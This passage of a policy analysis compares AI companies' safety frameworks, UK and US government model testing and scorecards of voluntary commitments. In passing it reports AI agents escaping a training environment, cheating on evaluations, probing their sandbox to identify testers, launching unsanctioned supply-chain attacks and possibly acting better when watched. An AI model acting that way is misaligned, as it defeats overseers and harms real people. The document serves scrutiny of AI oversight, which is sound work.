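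That change is smaller than it sounds. The old grade took safeguards into account, so a well-protected Larch could have scored medium and gone on sale. Under the new system, OpenAI could still sell the same model with the same filters, but would grade it high. A more serious problem is that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the filters work. For this reason, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which found the new version better organised, concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

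Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe enough) before broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. That argument would depend heavily on how the company measures biological risk. In September 2025 it redefined its threshold in terms of the additional harm expected from people with low or medium resources. Under that definition, Larch's developer could argue that checks on buyers keep the additional harm small. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, describes the stricter security as an improvement but the new governance section as thin and the external accountability as limited.

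| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who judges the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Trust must approve if the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks | The board | Nobody outside the company |
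| What a government gets | Public Risk Reports, plus advice on threats from new kinds of weapon | Published test results with each major release | Under an aim added in February 2025, information about serious unmitigated risks |
| Who changes the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership, after a review by the advisory group | The company, which has issued four versions since May 2024 |

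### What the companies loosened and tightened

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. It loosened some rules just as the stricter ones began to cause difficulty. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, as it admitted on its policy page. That October it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter deadline had made staff favour frequent tests over thorough ones. This is plausible, but the extension was also partly a response to the missed deadline.

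In March 2025 Anthropic abandoned a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. The promise was meant to stop the company from building a model before it knew how to recognise the next danger. Anthropic said that its thresholds did not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That makes sense for a danger like Larch's, since a novice is more likely to get around a chatbot's filters than to recruit an engineer to steal the model.

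Other revisions made the policy stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for models that help state weapons programmes. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July 2026 the company promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports. But the same update narrowed guaranteed access to a completely unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

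In its most important loosening, OpenAI has since April 2025 reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that this could apply even to a model OpenAI rated critical. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind had added a similar qualification in February 2025, saying that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

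Still, in an early edition of its study, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it compared, including all three discussed here. Anthropic's conditions were the best known.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this commitment with two lists. One contains measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do. The other contains measures the whole industry should take to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

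The first of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

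The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that models crossing its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but the American government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth.

Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that reaching the top level of RAND's security scale was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until reaching that level could have meant pausing indefinitely.

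These reasons rested on an argument about competition. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one sets the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models, which may leave the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. If it has a clear lead over all its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

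Both promises apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. To qualify, a model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. A model like Larch could fall well short of this threshold and still help someone start a pandemic. Anthropic plans to maintain safeguards for such a model but does not promise to delay if they prove inadequate.

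### The case against the change

As Anthropic prepared to go public in November 2026, the organisers of a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" cited the February decision among their grievances, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Max Tegmark, who signed the statement and chairs the Future of Life Institute, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

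The timing supports the critics. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the main threshold for automated AI research, but said that a crossing by its models was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it removed its unconditional promise to pause. Such a promise is most needed when a company's models are approaching a threshold and competitors are close behind, so removing it then gives up much of its value.

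The change could also lead other companies to weaken their promises. Anthropic says its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and they may copy a more lenient policy too. However, both companies had already made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did, so Anthropic was partly following them.

Anthropic's defenders can fairly say the old promise was never absolute. The company could always revise its policy, and the 2024 version already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy also requires more openness about this choice. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its rivals are dangerous anyway, it has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, and both the board and the Trust must approve. It also has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

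In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It did so in November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety without a binding promise. But a pause in general release can leave training and internal use untouched, and the company can end it whenever it likes. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic's February decision made holding back a model depend more on the company's willingness.

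### Does the new policy fit the Seoul promise?

At the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the company's thresholds, with no exception for competition.

Anthropic's new policy and its Seoul promise agree when Anthropic can make a model safe enough. They also largely agree when it cannot but has a highly capable model and a clear lead, because the policy then commits it to wait. They conflict when Anthropic cannot contain the risk and a careless rival is close behind. In that case, the Seoul promise requires Anthropic to stop, while the policy allows it to continue if its leaders think the benefits justify the risk and, where the argument for continuing relies heavily on the rival, if the board and the Trust approve.

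Anthropic's policy sets thresholds by what models can do and requires the company to assess absolute risk, but lets it proceed even when that risk is high. The Seoul text allows a company to base a threshold on an estimate of risk, so Anthropic could try to reconcile its policy with that text by redefining its threshold to count only the danger its model adds to what rivals have already created. A model that added little danger would then stay below the threshold, even if the overall danger was high.

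The Seoul text also lets companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic did so at length, so publishing the new policy did not break the promise. Anthropic would break it by going ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold, and no public evidence shows that it has. However, it has reserved the right to act in a way that the Seoul promise, on its ordinary reading, forbids. OpenAI reserved a similar right in 2025, though its exception is narrower because of its condition about overall risk.

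### A limit that all developers could share

If stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, companies could agree to stop at the same point. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of this kind on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on how capable their models may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September, after an agent broke out of its training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

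A shared limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A score of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower scores are better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well.

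OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the scientific case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a week before the proposal. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although they would help competitors see where the company stood.

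Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. This does not necessarily meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a possible sign of automated research. The policy refers to progress in overall capabilities, which does not have to change at the same rate as loss. OpenAI also measured loss on its own computer code, which makes direct comparison with other companies difficult.

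Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can game it, and such a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

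*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a limit on pretraining loss would have treated the two models as equals.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capabilities improved about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because developers would put more effort into the kinds of training the cap didn't restrict.

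A limit on pre-training perplexity can be gamed. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

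Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the perplexity cap was in force. If someone then lifted or broke the cap, capabilities could jump. They still support the cap because it would provide more time and companies could improve the standard later, but they would prefer a standard that also restricted this hidden progress.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the number California uses to define a frontier model. Better algorithms had improved capabilities more than extra computation had. His criticism therefore does not mean that governments should go back to measuring training computation.

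Neither perplexity nor computation would be enough to identify Larch. Two models can predict text equally well overall while one knows far more virology, so companies would still need tests for particular dangers. A general limit better addresses the fear that all of a model's abilities will grow beyond what people can supervise. OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Kaplan's main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight, so they agree more about the danger than about how to measure it.

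OpenAI's post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Larsen and colleagues would give the decision to an independent third party. Its technical auditors could read companies' training code and data, and could train a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

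## Government testing of models by agreement

Government scientists in Britain and the United States already do part of the auditing that Larsen and colleagues propose. They test frontier models before release, sometimes in versions without safeguards, and tell the developers what they find. But the testing depends on agreements with the developers, so a company can withhold a model or ignore the results.

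### How a test works

Suppose Larch's developer gives the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) two months before release. AISI's October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes what its staff would want and do.

They would ask for more access than a customer gets. Besides the version the company plans to sell, they would want a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They would also want to switch off the filters around the model and to fine-tune it. Biologists who had only the commercial version might keep getting refusals and never learn that Larch can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. They would use the unrestricted version to find out what Larch could do for someone who stole its weights or got past its safeguards, and the commercial version to find out how hard those safeguards are to get past.

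The testing has up to three rounds. Larch would begin by answering many questions about laboratory methods, and another AI model would grade the answers against criteria that experts wrote. This takes one to two weeks, including the report. If the scores are worrying, staff spend another week or two trying to get better answers out of the model and inventing new attacks on its safeguards. Larch would almost certainly go on to the last round, in which biologists question it at length. The institute may also compare how well novices using the model and novices using only an internet search do on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. This can take several weeks.

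If the last round takes four weeks and the others take two each, Larch's developer gets the full results around the day it planned to release the model. The institute has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model to save time, but in 2024 nobody had settled how similar the two would need to be.

To test hacking skills, the institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model working alone has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Other tests concern loss of control. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, planned to check whether models could copy themselves online, deceive people, or build AI models more capable than themselves.

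The institute could not test every model, so it chose which models to test partly by how much computation their training used. It admitted that this method might miss some dangerous models. The method looks weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed how little computation some of its frontier models needed.

Both sides have secrets to protect during a test. The institute uses code names for the main companies and for each pre-release exercise, and limits which staff can see what. In return, it wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its questions. This would help prevent them from training models to do well on its tests, a practice that one of Gladstone's informants described.

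### How much a result proves

A low score would not prove that Larch is harmless, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be measuring the most a model could do for a determined attacker. In 2026 it reported that standard tests limit how much computation a model can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the model appears.

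A model's own behavior can also distort test results. In July 2026 the institute said it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In April it had put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to reveal nothing about its surroundings. The agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators, and a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is a serious problem for tests of loss of control, because a model that detects that the British government is testing it may behave better than it would elsewhere.

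The institute therefore doesn't certify models. In its 2024 statement, it said it did not aim to declare any system "safe", was not a regulator, and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Larch's developer could read an alarming report, decide that existing checks on buyers of biological materials were enough, and release the model on schedule.

Still, a report like this would be more useful to the government than a rumour. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's findings inform its work with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. The official who heard about Larch could use the report to warn health agencies or to argue for tighter checks on people who order biological materials. The company would also learn which attacks had beaten its safeguards, and could fix the weaknesses before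 criminals tried the same attacks.

### What the companies agreed to in Britain

In June 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised British researchers "early or priority access" to their models. Because of the word "or", a company could have given them priority access to a model already on sale and said it had kept its promise.

The Bletchley testing plan of November 2023 was clearer about timing, since it covered tests before and after release. The UK Government described it as a move away from relying on companies alone to determine whether their models were safe. The countries hoped to share results where relevant and to work towards common standards. But the announcement did not say how long testers would have access to a model, or what would happen if a company released one without a test.

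Five months later, Politico reported that the arrangement was not working. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies severe risks from AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI their models before release, and only London-based Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model then available to the public, without first allowing time for British testing.

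Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations. Others at the companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay releases. The newsletter took these objections as a strong sign that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

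Some of its readers doubted that there had been a commitment to break. One suspected that Politico's account had become garbled as people passed it on. Another thought the "agreement" was only a discussion session at the summit, which had produced nothing specific.

A longer reply pointed out that Sunak had announced a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. It also quoted an article saying that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave to the government's AI taskforce. The companies did not dispute this when Politico asked them for comment, although they could have if they had agreed to nothing. The reply concluded that they had probably made a verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but had not broken a specific written promise.

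On the fairest reading of the public evidence, the companies seem to have made some commitment to testing. Clark and Meta explained why testing was hard or inappropriate, which would be an odd defence if the companies had promised nothing. But Sunak's government is partly to blame, because it announced a landmark agreement without publishing terms that anyone could enforce or check.

The AI Security Institute was more positive about the companies. In May 2024, it said it had seen "real engagement" from them and had tested one frontier model before its release. One model in six months is consistent with Politico's report. Access then improved, and by November the institute listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. Developers' obligations to the institute came into question again in 2025, over Google's Gemini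 2.5 Pro.

### What UK AISI has found

The institute's first published results came from models that were already available. It found that leading models correctly answered about 5% of 101 microbiology questions in 2021 and 60% in 2023. Simple prompts immediately got past some models' safeguards. In many cases, however, the models gave users roughly the same information as a web search. Their main advantage was that they could coach users and help them troubleshoot, although they were often wrong.

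After two years of tests, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that safeguards were improving, but testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that found general-purpose attacks on even the best-defended systems. Whether safeguards can be bypassed is among the most useful things a government can learn about a model like Larch, whose danger depends on novices getting past its filters.

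The results on hacking have become more alarming. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.) A company has little reason to publicise such a result about its own product, so the finding is a good argument for government testers who can publish.

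The institute also measured how soon open-weight models match closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. When testers find a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, the government may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download an open model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

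Testing dangerous models is itself risky. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under the institute's supervision took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Models have done the same in companies' own tests. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and improved the security of its test environment, but said it still had work to do. The incident is a reason to be careful about how many organisations receive unreleased models, especially versions without safeguards.

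### The American agreements

The agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 led to two published evaluations that year. The institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. For o1, NIST says that the two institutes had a limited period of access, ran separate but complementary tests, and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also published a technical report explaining their methods and results in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, so outside scientists could check how the governments had reached their conclusions.

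The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the announcement a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. Meta was not among the companies named.

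The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so American testers get some of the access that their British colleagues asked for in 2024. Experts from other agencies can take part, for instance when a test requires knowledge of weapons that CAISI's staff lack. The agreements are also meant to help the government compare American and foreign AI. In July, CAISI and UK AISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than leading American closed models.

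By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not been released. NIST did not say how many took place before release, how many found a serious danger, or whether any company changed its plans as a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The joint reports of 2024 therefore appeared only because the institutes and companies chose to publish them.

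### Executive Order 14409

The May announcement described CAISI as the industry's main contact in government for testing. Four weeks later, President Trump gave the most important decisions about hacking tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. It sets out roughly this procedure:

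1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies measure the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA director decides whether it has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
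4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. This order makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because a water company can repair its systems before criminals get the same tool. But 30 days is short by British standards, because it would cover the institute's two quicker rounds but might leave no time for the most intensive one.

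Every step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It also pointed out that federal systems would hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which could attract spies.

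A company might nevertheless hesitate to refuse. The administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An American test cannot itself stop a release, but the government that receives the results may find another way to stop it. This gives the tests more influence but also gives developers a reason to avoid them, since a company that volunteers a model might lose control of when it can sell it.

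The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they had met the deadline, citing a White House official. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics, or when companies would begin using the framework. Keeping the benchmark's questions secret is easy to justify, but it is much harder to see what an attacker could learn from the start date.

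The British and American arrangements differ in several ways:

| | UK AISI | Agreements with CAISI | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides models | Companies that volunteer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as of May 2026 | Companies that volunteer |
| Main dangers tested | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control, harm to society | National security risks; biology, hacking and AI development for o1 | Hacking |
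| Time for a test | One week to several weeks | "Limited period" for o1 | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Who sees the results | The company, security partners and foreign counterparts; the public sees a selection | The company and government experts; the public saw some reports until 2026 | Government agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

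### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to expand access to foreign partners as quickly as possible.

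*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. If UK AISI could test these models only after launch, it could still warn the British government about them, but it would be too late to help the companies fix a problem before customers had the models.

A senior American official said the purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Meta had made much the same argument in 2024 to explain why it did not need to cooperate with Britain.

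The security argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals use, each extra copy of the model increases the risk that it will be stolen before the hospitals can fix those flaws. But British hospitals may use the same software, and UK AISI needed the models only for testing. The o1 evaluation also benefited from having two teams with different tests. If American testers missed a problem, a British team that got the model only after them would have less time to find it.

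The administration soon reversed the restriction, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times described the reversal as giving American developers more latitude to cooperate with Britain. Even so, the British institute had lost early access to important models because of one request from Washington, even though it had agreements with developers, willing companies and more money than its American counterpart.

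### Who CAISSI's staff answer to

In 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of director of the American centre after four days. Chris Fall took over and resigned a few months later. By November the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was also running it. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

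CAISSI's reporting line also changed. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

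Critics told the Associated Press that politics might now affect decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows this has happened. But Cairncross's office had asked companies weeks earlier to keep models from British testers, and he advises the NSA director on which models count as covered. If he also supervises CAISSI's officials, the same small group can influence which models the government tests, who else may test them, and what the public hears about the results.

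Others see advantages in the move. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. CAISSI was never fully independent of politics, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves the president. The main loss may be clarity about who gives the orders, since Congress has a harder time finding out who told staff to stop publishing or to change a conclusion when they report to someone informally.

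### How much secrecy testing needs

Some of the work has to be secret. Test questions lose their value once developers have them, and a detailed account of how Larch failed could help someone make the virus. UK AISI also points out that a careful study of how an attack might happen often requires sensitive information about real attackers. Companies are probably also more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they know competitors will not read about it.

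Governments can still publish some results. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential but has told the public that GPT-6 Astra attempted more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than its predecessors. Readers can act on that information without knowing how to repeat the test. The Associated Press compared the American approach with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. Crash test results are easier to publish because nobody can use them to build a weapon, but the comparison is fair for the general results of AI tests.

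Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, no outside expert could notice. The NSA may also have its own interest in the outcome, because a presidential memorandum issued three days after the executive order told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

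As a remedy, the federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to check the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and staff with the right skills, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is restricted. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a company without early access could at least find out why.

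The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the research centres already work under contract. Its plan would allow outside scrutiny without making the benchmark public. However, the centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work.

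## How far the promises were kept

No public body had the job of checking whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments or the Seoul commitments. Academics, research groups and campaigners have done this instead, mostly by reading what the companies chose to publish. Their verdicts depend heavily on the standard they use. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that Anthropic had kept its White House commitments and gave it 80%. The research group SaferAI compared Anthropic's safety framework with risk management in industries such as aviation and gave it 34%, though this was the highest of the twelve scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

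### Thirty questions about eight promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that joined the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. For the promise on model weights, for example, they asked whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it limits access to staff who need it, and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats.

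A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the promises.

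OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Wang and colleagues published every company's points, so anyone can redo the sum:

| Promise | OpenAI's points | Where it lacked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme for detecting insider threats |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Watermarks and similar tools | 4 of 4 | |
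| Public reports | 5 of 7 | The model's limitations; the uses that suit it |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | Giving its trust and safety team enough power or resources |
| Helping with society's problems | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| **Total** | **25 of 30** | |

Every point has the same value, so public reporting counts for more than twice as much as protecting model weights. If each promise had equal weight, OpenAI would score 85%, and the average for all 16 companies would fall by about four percentage points, to 49%.

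Wang and colleagues report in their published abstract that the companies scored 52% on average. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures are slightly uncertain because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists it among the 11 companies with no points for protecting model weights, but the detailed table gives it full marks. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average for weights is 23%, which is still low. The inconsistency also explains most of the gap between the 52% in the abstract and the 53% in the results.

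### Silence and breach look alike

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without saying so publicly. Except for reports on new models, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company with excellent security would still score zero for security if it published nothing about it.

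A zero can be misleading, as Google's score for sharing information with governments shows. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point, for their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. Google scored zero, although *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute for testing. An official who relied on the score would have thought Google less cooperative than it was.

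Companies also have a reasonable excuse for saying little about how they protect weights, since the details could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much danger. Some of the zeros matter less because several of the 16 companies largely don't develop models and have few weights to steal. Governments can best use the zeros to decide which companies to question, since the scores don't show which companies' weights a spy could steal.

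Some of the points are also misleading. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Half of the companies got full marks for watermarks only because they made no models that generate sound or images. Without the watermark points, the overall average would drop to about 47%.

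More importantly for catastrophic risk, a company earns points on the red-teaming indicators for testing its model, whatever the tests find. Larch's developer could earn all three points by testing the model thoroughly, publishing an account of the tests and then releasing the model even if the tests showed it was dangerous.

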